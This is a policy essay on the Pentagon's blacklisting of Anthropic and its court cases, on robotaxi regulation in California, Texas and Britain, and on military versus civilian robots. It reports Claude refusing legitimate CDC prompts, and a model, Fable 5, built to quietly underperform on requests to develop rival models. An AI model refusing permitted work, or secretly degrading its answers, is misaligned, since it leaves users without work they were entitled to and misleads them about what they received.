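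Hegseth relied on two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the newer statute lets a company petition the federal appeals court in Washington directly. Anthropic therefore filed two suits on 9 March.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
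| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | 27 August, mainly for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon by 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had not given the company a chance to respond first. She also held that the statute did not apply to Anthropic, because she read it as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement about contract terms. Her order blocks Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's instruction to contractors and the designation under the older law. The Pentagon can still buy its AI from another company.

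Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in Washington, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. An Associated Press report, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), says the majority had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in San Francisco but did not think the newer law required a bad motive. The wording of the two statutes helps explain how both rulings could stand. The older law refers to an adversary, which hardly describes a company with good intentions, while the newer law refers to a person, a term that includes a company manipulating a product for reasons it considers noble.

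Both rulings stand for now, so the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but other agencies may keep it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as open in mid-November.

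### What Anthropic could do after delivery

Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation if the company felt that someone had crossed its red lines. If true, this would be a serious form of developer control, because troops might lose a tool they depended on if Anthropic's executives disapproved of the mission.

Anthropic replied in sworn declarations that its part in the deployment ends once it hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that, it said, it cannot see what users ask Claude, alter the model or shut it down. The model doesn't change by itself either. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model and supply that as a replacement. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model before approving it.

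The government offered no evidence against any of this, and its argument changed. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. By 24 March he was writing only about the risk from new versions. The government later told Lin that real-time access to a deployed model was not its "true concern".

Anthropic had therefore kept one of the four powers that make up control. It could set Claude's behaviour before delivery, but afterwards it could not see what the model did, change the model or stop it. Yutong could in theory strand a bus it has sold, so it has more power over that bus than Anthropic had over a delivered copy of Claude Gov.

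A developer with no technical access may still have influence through its customers. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy. This reading of the contract seems right, but a commander could reasonably object that an exception requiring a telephone call is of little use when missiles are a few minutes away and the only available defence falls under one of the limits.

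Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with another supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He did not identify anything the company had done to stop it, and Amodei confirmed afterwards that Anthropic had no objection. The executive had only asked a question, but officials who already distrusted the company may have heard it as a warning.

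### What goes into the next version

The appeals court was more concerned with how Anthropic builds its models. It focused on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In the passages that Huamani quotes, the majority notes that by its own admission Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent tasks it does not want the model to perform. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that the company "might manipulate Claude's design" so that the model failed at work the Pentagon thought the contract allowed.

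This is compatible with Lin's findings about access. Suppose Anthropic delivers a model in January and the Pentagon approves it. Anthropic can no longer access or change that copy. In June the company delivers a replacement trained to refuse to rank targets for an unsupervised drone. Once officials install it, Anthropic has changed what the military's software will do without accessing the Pentagon's computers.

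The two judges also disagreed about how well testing protects the Pentagon. Lin pointed out that it tests each model on the kinds of task it has in mind and decides when to deploy it. That works well for a refusal that comes up often. If the June model refuses one relevant request in 100, a trial of 1,000 such requests is almost certain to reveal it. If the model refuses only one in 10,000, the chance that the same trial misses the problem is

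0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90.

So nine in ten trials would produce no refusals. If troops then made 50,000 requests a month, they would meet about five refusals, perhaps at bad moments. At the oral argument in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas worried that the model would still be unpredictable.

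The calculation is the same for every developer, however, and for accidental faults as well as deliberate ones. The government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. She found no articulable reason to think Anthropic would sabotage a model, and noted that officials had kept discussing how to use its newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

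Restrictions have unintentionally interfered with government work before. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, presumably because questions about disease can resemble questions about biological weapons. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A similar refusal during a battle would be harder to fix in time.

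A later episode makes the fear of hidden restrictions more plausible. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model called Fable 5, and its technical documentation disclosed that the model would, without telling the user, be less effective on requests aimed at developing rival frontier models. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make these safeguards visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). According to Fortune (2026), it would still downgrade some requests. The episode came three months after the designation, so it can't have justified that decision, and it affected commercial customers, not the military. But it shows that a well-meaning developer may decide to degrade a model's answers in ways users can't detect.

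Katsas also wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, quoted in Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has no way to switch off a delivered copy of Claude Gov, so "shutting down" can only mean that the model refuses a task.

Henderson thought the majority had misread the law. She wrote that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. At the oral argument she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

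Her distinction matters in practice, whatever the statute means. A commander who knows in advance that Claude won't choose targets can give that job to people or to another system, which isn't possible if the commander first learns of the restriction under fire. If the law treats an announced restriction the same as a concealed one, a developer has less reason to announce it.

### Who commands, and who may refuse

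The Pentagon's best argument is that Americans elect a president and a Congress to decide how the country fights, and can vote them out, but did not elect Amodei. If every supplier of software, radios and engines could decide which lawful missions its product served, the armed forces could not plan, and each company would have a small say in foreign policy. The limits now in dispute might protect civilians, but another company could use the same power to favour an ally it did business with.

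In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Trump's supporters are not the only ones to object. A Tech Policy Press commentary that also criticises AI companies for abandoning their voluntary promises calls contract terms of this kind "reverse regulation" because private firms are setting rules for public institutions.

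Anthropic's best argument is that a developer may know better than its customer where a product will fail. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not an attempt to second-guess how it ran operations. A company that makes helicopter cables can refuse to certify one for ten tonnes without taking command of the army, which can buy a stronger cable elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

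The comparison works for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic objected that Claude was not reliable enough, but it doesn't really work for surveillance. Anthropic would have objected to surveillance even if Claude were very good at finding patterns in the records of millions of Americans, because it thought the law was out of date. That is a political judgement, on which a developer has no special expertise, but people and companies often refuse work for political reasons, and a free country usually lets them.

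These arguments can both hold if the government can find another supplier. It can then command the military while a developer declines to sell to it. The arguments conflict when the product has no good substitute, because a refusal then comes close to a veto, or when the government punishes the refusal. Hegseth said there were many other suppliers. If so, the Pentagon could simply have ended the contract, and it had much less reason to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic on matters unrelated to defence. The government had stopped defending that part of Hegseth's order by the time of Lin's ruling. An early analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, accepted that Claude raised real questions about a supplier's reliability but argued that the designation went beyond the statute.

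Anthropic's conditions could also have been clearer. Another writer in Lawfare, who supports the company's suit, advised it that its red lines "need some refinement". "Lethal autonomous warfare" presumably covers a drone that hunts soldiers by itself, but it is less clear whether it covers a ship's gun that shoots down missiles and might hit a crewed aircraft. Like a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would probably leave out a system such as Lavender, in which a human approves each strike.

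### What OpenAI and SpaceX kept

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting. Under the contract extracts that OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction appears to add little to the rules that already bind the Pentagon, although OpenAI said the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later, weaker policy would not loosen the restriction. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work a few days earlier.

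Yet OpenAI may have kept more technical control than Anthropic did. It said it would supply its models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters on them, and involve staff with security clearances. That arrangement would in principle let OpenAI block a request, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. Amodei dismissed the filters as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press. He was describing a competitor that had just taken his customer, but outsiders can't check whether he was right because the filters protect classified work. If the Pentagon's real worry was that a developer might interfere during an operation, it should worry more about a model the developer helps to run than about one the developer has handed over.

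Starlink, the satellite internet network of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, is a wartime example of that kind of control. Ukrainian forces have relied on it since 2022 to communicate, watch video from drones and steer some of them. SpaceX runs the network continuously and can decide where a terminal works.

In September 2022, Musk refused an urgent Ukrainian request to enable Starlink coverage near Crimea. He said he feared that SpaceX would become complicit in a major act of war. The most famous account, in Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, wrongly said that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage there, so that Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection as they approached the Russian fleet. Isaacson soon corrected himself, saying that the coverage had not been on.

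Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered an actual shutdown later in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, in areas including part of the Kherson region. Its sources said that troops lost communications and drone surveillance. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether it was. But nobody disputes the refusal over Crimea, and in February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

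Even in the account most favourable to Musk, a businessman decided during the attack how far another country's drones could go. Anthropic never had that power over Claude Gov. SpaceX has also used its control in Ukraine's favour. In February 2026, Ukraine had to ask SpaceX to block terminals that Russian forces were using, some of them on attack drones, and the company worked with the Ukrainian government to do so.

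### Whether either outcome is public control

If Anthropic's conditions had survived, they would have restrained the executive but would not have given the public control. Voters could not have changed them, and Anthropic could have dropped them at any time to win a larger contract. The Pentagon's victory in Washington leaves decisions with the executive, so the public's control depends on how well Congress and the courts can check the executive.

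Congress had tried to check designations like this one. The older statute requires the defence secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they were inadequate. Lin found that Hegseth had sent six identical letters without any such discussion, and the committees did not ask for more. Neither statute deals with what AI may do in war. If Congress passed a law on that, the Pentagon's promise to stay within the law would constrain it more.

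Lin ruled on whether the government had punished a critic and followed the rules, and the appeals court ruled on whether Hegseth had stayed within his powers. Neither decided whether a model like Claude should direct weapons. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it said that doing so would mean "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active conflict. Such caution is understandable, since judges know little about running a war, but it also means that courts are least likely to intervene during a conflict, when the military uses these systems most.

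Secrecy weakens all of these checks. The public learned about the "all lawful uses" demand largely because Anthropic objected in public and then sued, after which the government filed its whole record on the court's open docket. If a company quietly accepts the same terms, there is no such record. People also can't learn from a contract how soldiers use a model on a classified network. Anthropic couldn't see that use either, so its condition on autonomous warfare depended on the Pentagon's honesty from the start.

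The government can also use a developer's technical control for its own purposes. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic runs for its customers. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, reports the company's statement that it could comply in time only by disabling access for everyone. Krikorian complained that no rules described how the government could turn off such a model. In March the government had accused Anthropic of being able to switch off a model that Anthropic couldn't reach. The June order caused a shutdown of models that Anthropic could reach, and customers who had done nothing wrong lost access.

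A statute could address both sides' strongest complaints. Congress could specify which decisions about force a model may not make alone, require independent reliability tests before any weapon uses a model, and have the results sent to its committees, in secret where necessary. Elected representatives would then set the limit, and it would bind every supplier, including those willing to sell without one. Developers could contribute what they know about their models' failures without making the final decision. A Congress that agreed with the administration might refuse to pass such a law, leaving only the Pentagon's own policies and whatever its suppliers were prepared to refuse as limits.

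## Robotaxis and the powers of public authorities

American states have written detailed rules for robotaxis, although Congress has not decided which choices an AI model may make in war. In California a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The DMV tightened its rules in April 2026, and on 11 November it barred Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, from every freeway in the state.

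Public bodies therefore have some power to set a robotaxi's behaviour in advance, monitor it, change how it behaves and stop it. But these powers are divided among city, state and national governments, and the city whose streets the cars block usually has the least power.

### Permission to drive

American road law assumes a human driver. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles, and the states decide who may drive them. A robotaxi's software is both part of the vehicle and its driver, so both levels of government have a claim to regulate it. Federal law bars states from setting their own standards for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard already covers. The federal standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes and seat belts, so the states have a good deal of room to decide whether a machine drives well enough.

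According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to open a commercial service. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the cars are safe enough. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the company has to describe how its evidence supports that argument but need not hand over all of the evidence, which may be highly technical and voluminous. That is understandable for an agency with limited staff, but it means officials start from the company's own summary.

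The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to apply again before making certain changes, such as entering a new area, using a new type of road or raising its cars' top speed by more than 15 mph. It doesn't require a new application for an ordinary software update, so Waymo can change how all its cars behave at a junction overnight without asking the DMV. Requiring approval for every update would give the public more control, but it would also delay fixes.

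### A ticket for a car without a driver

California's traffic law used to require an officer to present a ticket to a human driver, so police could not ticket a robotaxi that ran a red light. Assemblymember Phil Ting introduced Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024 to close this loophole. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that his first version would have required police to cite the company for its car's violations. He removed that requirement in August 2024 after consulting the Highway Patrol and the council that runs the state's courts.

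The bill created a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. Since 1 July 2026 it has worked as follows:

1. An officer who sees an apparent violation may write down the offence, time, place and number plate, and confirm that the automated system was driving.
2. If the officer has stopped the car, the notice goes in with the registration papers or to a company representative at the scene. Otherwise the officer sends it to the company and the DMV within 72 hours.
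3. The company must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked it as urgent because the car seemed dangerous.
4. The DMV may ask for sensor data and video of the incident.

The notice carries no fine. Under *Vehicle Code section 38752*, as reproduced by Public.Law, it creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it. The DMV announced that police could now "cite" companies for moving violations, which makes the notice sound more like a ticket than it is. Critics told Mission Local that the companies were still treated more leniently than human drivers.

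The critics are right about a single offence, but fines would probably have little effect on a company this size. If Waymo received 100 tickets a month at $500 each, it would pay $50,000 and could treat that as a running cost. After a hundred notices about the same mistake, the DMV might decide to restrict Waymo's permit, which would cost the company far more. The scheme works only if officers bother to write notices that carry no penalty and the DMV acts on them.

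### Thirty seconds and two minutes

Assembly Bill 1777 also deals with robotaxis that get in the way of emergency crews. Its text, available on FindLaw, took effect on 1 July 2026. A company must run a telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds. Each car must have a two-way voice device that lets a firefighter beside it reach a person within 30 seconds. Whoever answers must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it, let the firefighter move it or make it move as directed. The DMV may not renew or expand a company's permit unless the company certifies that it meets these requirements. Waymo had fallen far short of them during San Francisco's blackout.

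Officials can also order robotaxis out of an area. A dispatcher, police officer or other first responder sends the company a message that gives the location, for example as an address or coordinates, and how long the cars must stay away. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The official can later extend the time.

The two-minute deadline applies only to sending the instruction. If a dispatcher sends a message at 9:05, the company must instruct its cars by 9:07, but a car stuck in traffic could still be there at 9:20 without the company having missed that deadline. A stricter draft from the California DMV (2025) would have prohibited robotaxis from operating in the area until the public agency reopened it. Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute, and the DMV agreed. The final version requires the company only to issue the instruction.

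In its announcement, by contrast, the DMV told the public that any robotaxi inside the zone must leave and none may enter. The DMV has general powers to restrict a company whose cars ignore an order, so it may be able to enforce this in practice, but only after a violation.

The statute sets no maximum size for the area. During the blackout, a San Francisco dispatcher with this power might have ordered Waymo's cars out of a whole district without waiting for the company to answer the mayor. Of all the powers in these rules, this one comes closest to giving a city a stop button. But it applies only in a sudden emergency, and a car already waiting for remote help may not be able to leave.

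### What Cruise did not mention

California's regulators now collect much more data on commercial robotaxis. Companies must give the DMV the crash reports they send to NHTSA, and quarterly reports on miles driven and immobilised cars. The quarterly reports should contain some of what Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors. The DMV also dropped an older test report that counted every time the automation was switched off, because the count included routine precautions. This seems sensible, since the old report made a company with cautious test drivers look worse than one with reckless ones.

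The DMV can ask for more information about any incident. A company must make a good-faith effort to reply within a "reasonable time", which can be shorter if the danger may be immediate. If it doesn't reply, it can lose its permit. But officials have to know what to ask about, which they didn't in 2023.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

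Cruise's staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the staff had shown officials the video only up to the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the staff had meant to inform officials by playing the video, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm also found that poor internet connections had probably prevented officials at some meetings from seeing all of the video clearly.

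On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

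The DMV had the power to stop Cruise, but for 11 days it did not know it had a reason to. It found out because a second agency had looked at the same crash. Regulators who depend on a company's data need such independent sources, as well as penalties that make concealment worse for the company than disclosure. Losing the permits was a heavier penalty for General Motors than the $500,000 fine, which was small for a company of its size.

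The 2026 rules do not fully solve this problem. Companies must record and keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the robotaxi dragged the woman after the collision. The DMV can also request later footage, but only if it suspects that the footage shows something relevant.

### When the repair is a download

Recalls are the federal government's main way to change cars already on the road. A manufacturer that identifies a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair the cars free of charge. If it refuses, NHTSA can investigate and eventually order a recall. When the defect is a cracked brake hose, for example, owners take their cars to a garage, and the agency can count the hoses replaced.

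A robotaxi company usually owns its whole fleet and can send a software repair to every car overnight, sometimes before it has filed the recall report. NHTSA does not approve the new software first. The agency can soon record that 100% of the cars have the remedy, but this shows only that the new software is installed. It may take months to find out whether the cars now drive properly.

A recall does not always fix the fault, as Waymo's trouble with roadworks shows. In May 2026 the company paused freeway rides, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because its software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that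 the cars returned to freeways in July, and by November they were driving into work zones again. The school-bus recall of December 2025 had not fully fixed the problem it addressed either.

This doesn't prove that the June update was useless. Suppose Waymo's cars meet 500 closed work zones a night and wrongly enter five of them. An update that prevents 90% of these errors would still leave one every other night, on average. To judge the update, a regulator needs to know how many closures the cars met and handled correctly, and only the company is likely to have that number.

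California can also suspend cars immediately while a federal recall of their driving system is open, but only the cars the recall covers. If the company can complete the recall overnight, the state may have that power for only a few hours.

### Barring Waymo from the freeways

In November the DMV used a different power, which lets it restrict a permit immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard. It can limit how many cars operate, where, on what types of road, at what hours and in what weather, or require a human in the car. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV imposed the restriction on 11 November, six days after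 the first incident, and the public learned of it on 17 November (Potter, 2026).

Waymo may ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. It ends when Waymo satisfies the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Waymo can still serve ordinary streets, so the DMV has dealt with the dangerous part of the service without closing the rest. The DMV might well have waited longer to act if it could only suspend a whole permit.

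Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV has no authority there, and residents of those places can't vote in California. They may be safer because of the DMV's decision, but Waymo could resume their freeway rides without the DMV's permission.

### Cities with the traffic but not the permit

Before a robotaxi service opens, the company must give each local authority in the area written notice of the roads, hours and starting date, with a contact. Those authorities have no right to refuse the service. In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services in San Francisco, over city officials' objections that stalled cars were obstructing firefighters. But the city owns its airport, and Waymo needed its permission to pick up passengers there.

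There are good reasons for this arrangement. A trip across the Bay Area may pass through several cities, and a car could hardly change its rules at every boundary. A council might also ban robotaxis to protect local taxi drivers, at the expense of passengers who can't drive. But the state agencies may take stalled cars less seriously than the people who have to get ambulances past them.

Texas goes further in excluding its cities. An earlier law barred cities and state agencies from regulating how automated vehicles operate. In 2025 the Texas Legislature passed *S.B. No. 2807*, which lifted the ban for state agencies but kept it for cities. Since 28 May 2026, every company that runs automated vehicles commercially has needed authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

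FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026) lists conditions that include obeying traffic law, carrying a recording device and being able to reach a safe state if the system fails. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) adds that companies need plans for dealing with emergency crews.

The Texas DMV announced in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) that the public can now submit complaints to it online. But The Dallas Express reports that the department is unlikely to act unless the car's behaviour could cause serious injury or death. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance might meet that test, but one that delays a commuter bus every morning would not, and the city could do nothing about it either.

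In May 2026, shortly before the state began to enforce its rules, Waymo suspended its service in Dallas, Austin, Houston and San Antonio because its cars had driven into floodwater. FOX 4's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in Dallas* also notes that Austin police had reported robotaxis failing to follow officers' hand signals and driving around barricades. Waymo was right to suspend service over the floods, but the company itself decided both to stop and when to return.

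Britain gives local authorities more power over robotaxis. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company needs a permit from the national government to run a taxi-like service, and the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London, must consent. The Act requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also makes it a crime to withhold relevant safety information or give false information, and senior managers can be prosecuted. Such a law would have given Cruise's managers more reason to disclose that their robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian.

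| | California | Texas | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who permits a robotaxi service | Two state agencies | State motor vehicle department | National government |
| What local authorities can do | Receive notice, and order cars out of an emergency area | Cannot regulate the vehicles' operation | Refuse consent to a taxi-like service |
| Main safety test | No unreasonable risk | State conditions, with action mainly on risks of serious injury or death | As safe as a careful and competent driver |

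British ministers planned to bring the whole Act into force only in the second half of 2027, after smaller pilot services, so it has a much shorter record than California's rules. The local veto could also fail in the way American legislators fear, if an authority used it to protect existing taxi firms from competition.

### How safe are they?

Fully independent studies of robotaxi crashes are still rare. Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida published one in *Nature Communications* in 2024. They matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver-assistance systems with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar circumstances. In most circumstances the automated vehicles seemed less likely to crash. But their odds of crashing were about five times as high as those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk, and about twice as high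 in turns.

That method is good at finding weak points but poor at measuring overall safety. The researchers compared crashes with other crashes, without knowing how many miles each kind of vehicle had driven in each condition. Their data also predate most of today's robotaxi driving.

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analyzed federal data on more recent driving and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars. For example, if the cars drive four times as far and the rate falls by a quarter, there will be three times as many crashes. The rate is more useful to a passenger judging the risk of a ride, but a fire department has to attend all of the crashes.

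The largest reductions come from studies in which Waymo took part. In 2024 Waymo's researchers and the insurer Swiss Re counted liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. At the rate in Swiss Re's records, human drivers would have had 78 claims for property damage and 26 for injury over that distance. Waymo had nine and two, reductions of 88% and 92%. The reductions were almost as large when Waymo was compared with recent car models with modern safety equipment. Claims are a useful measure because insurers have a financial reason to count them properly, but the injury percentage is based on only two Waymo claims.

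In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles. They reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. According to Potter, the company now claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause any injury. Outsiders can check part of this against the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, but Waymo supplies the mileage. Even if the true reductions are somewhat smaller, Waymo's cars very likely injure people less often than human drivers do.

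Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. In 2016 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as humans, the chance of no deaths in N miles would be about e^(−rN), where r is the human death rate per mile. That chance falls to 5% when

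N = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

The calculation assumes that the driver never changes, but Waymo revises its software throughout the year, so some of its miles were driven by versions it no longer uses. Most of the miles also come from ordinary streets, since Waymo's freeway service in California began only in November 2025. A good average on city streets is weak evidence of how well the cars handle roadworks on a freeway at night.

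### Whether a better record is enough

Some people think a much better safety record should settle the argument over public control of robotaxis, since the public wants control over cars mainly because cars hurt people. Suppose that over a given distance human drivers injure ten people and robotaxis injure two. Every restriction that sends passengers back to human drivers then causes eight more injuries over that distance, and those victims won't appear in videos of robotaxis driving badly. The public controls human drivers by setting a minimum standard, licensing those who meet it and punishing the worst, without voting on how each one behaves. On this view, a robotaxi that easily beats the standard should have at least the same freedom.

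Others reply that the average leaves out much of what people want to control. It doesn't count the minutes an ambulance loses behind a stalled car unless there is also a crash. It can hide a transfer of risk, since passengers may become much safer while people repairing a freeway at night become less safe. No number of safe miles can determine how much of a street robotaxis should be allowed to occupy, or who should be allowed to see the video they record. The company can also change the software after earning the record, so the public needs a way to notice if the new version is worse.

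The first argument is strong against banning robotaxis, and against rules that demand perfection from them while tolerating far more dangerous human drivers. It does little to show that the public can give up its powers, because people know about the good safety record largely through crash reports that regulators require. The DMV could bar Waymo's cars from freeways, where they kept repeating one dangerous mistake, without denying that they are safer on average.

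Many people support self-driving vehicles and also want them regulated more strictly. According to the California State Assembly (2024), Ting had ridden in a robotaxi and found it safe before he wrote his bill. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. The DMV now has to judge when Waymo is fit to return to the freeways, and it will rely mostly on evidence from Waymo.

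## How the problem differs between defence and civilian robots

A military drone and a self-driving car may have similar cameras, motors and software. They differ mostly in who uses them, against whom and under what rules. California's motor vehicle department could bar Waymo from the freeways, but no such agency could ground an army's drone if it kept making the same dangerous mistake.

### Six differences

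The last column of this table shows whether each difference makes losing control of military robots more likely, makes the consequences worse, or makes mistakes harder to correct.

| | Defence robots | Civilian robots | Effect on defence robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces the harm | Mostly foreigners, who have no vote on it | Mostly residents, many of whom can vote | Harder to correct |
| Secrecy | Classified records | Trade secrets, though regulators can demand data | Likelier and harder to correct |
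| Stopping | Often dangerous | Usually safe | Likelier and worse |
| An enemy | Jams, deceives and captures robots | Occasional hackers and vandals | Likelier and worse |
| Refusing and suing | Soldiers may refuse, but victims can rarely sue | Customers may refuse, and victims can sue | Harder to correct |
| Last word over the developer | The executive, which is also the customer | Regulators, legislatures and courts | Worse if the executive abuses it |

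People who live under a foreign army's drones can't vote out the government that sends them. The voters who could stop the drones face little of the danger, and may benefit if fewer of their own soldiers die. A mistake can therefore last longer than it would at home. Commanders still have some reason to fix it, because a drone that misidentifies vehicles may attack its own side. Civilian robots also harm people who have no say. Children and tourists can't vote in the cities where robotaxis drive, and residents of Dallas can vote for their city council, but it has no power over the cars.

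Armies have a better reason than companies to keep their robots' faults secret. If an army admitted that its drone couldn't recognise tanks covered in straw, the enemy would cover its tanks in straw. An army therefore has most reason to hide the faults that outsiders most need to know about, whereas Waymo can't use that argument to hide faults in how its cars respond to school buses. Secrecy also makes accidents more likely, because one army can't learn from a failure that another has concealed. A committee of legislators with security clearances could examine such faults without informing the enemy, if it had staff who understood them.

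A robotaxi that is unsure can usually stop, even if it sometimes blocks an ambulance. If a ship's missile-defence gun stops when it is unsure, a missile may hit the crew. Its designers therefore have good reason to make it keep firing in doubtful cases, though some of the targets will turn out to be airliners. But a drone circling in search of tanks can fly home or crash in an empty field, so its designers have less excuse for letting it attack when it is unsure.

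An enemy also makes a low failure rate in testing less reassuring. Suppose a vision system fails in one scene out of 10,000. A delivery robot will occasionally meet such a scene by chance, but an enemy who discovers what causes the failure can reproduce it every time. Civilian robots have adversaries too. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that placing a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet would immobilise it. But few of these adversaries have an army's budget, and Waymo's competitors don't jam its radio links as an enemy army might.

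The woman Cruise's robotaxi dragged along a San Francisco street reportedly received a settlement of at least $8 million, but a farmer abroad whom an American drone injured by mistake would probably get nothing from an American court. American law lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence, but not for combat in wartime or for injuries in another country. It also often protects contractors who built what the government specified. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, but as robots do more of the work, fewer soldiers are in a position to refuse.

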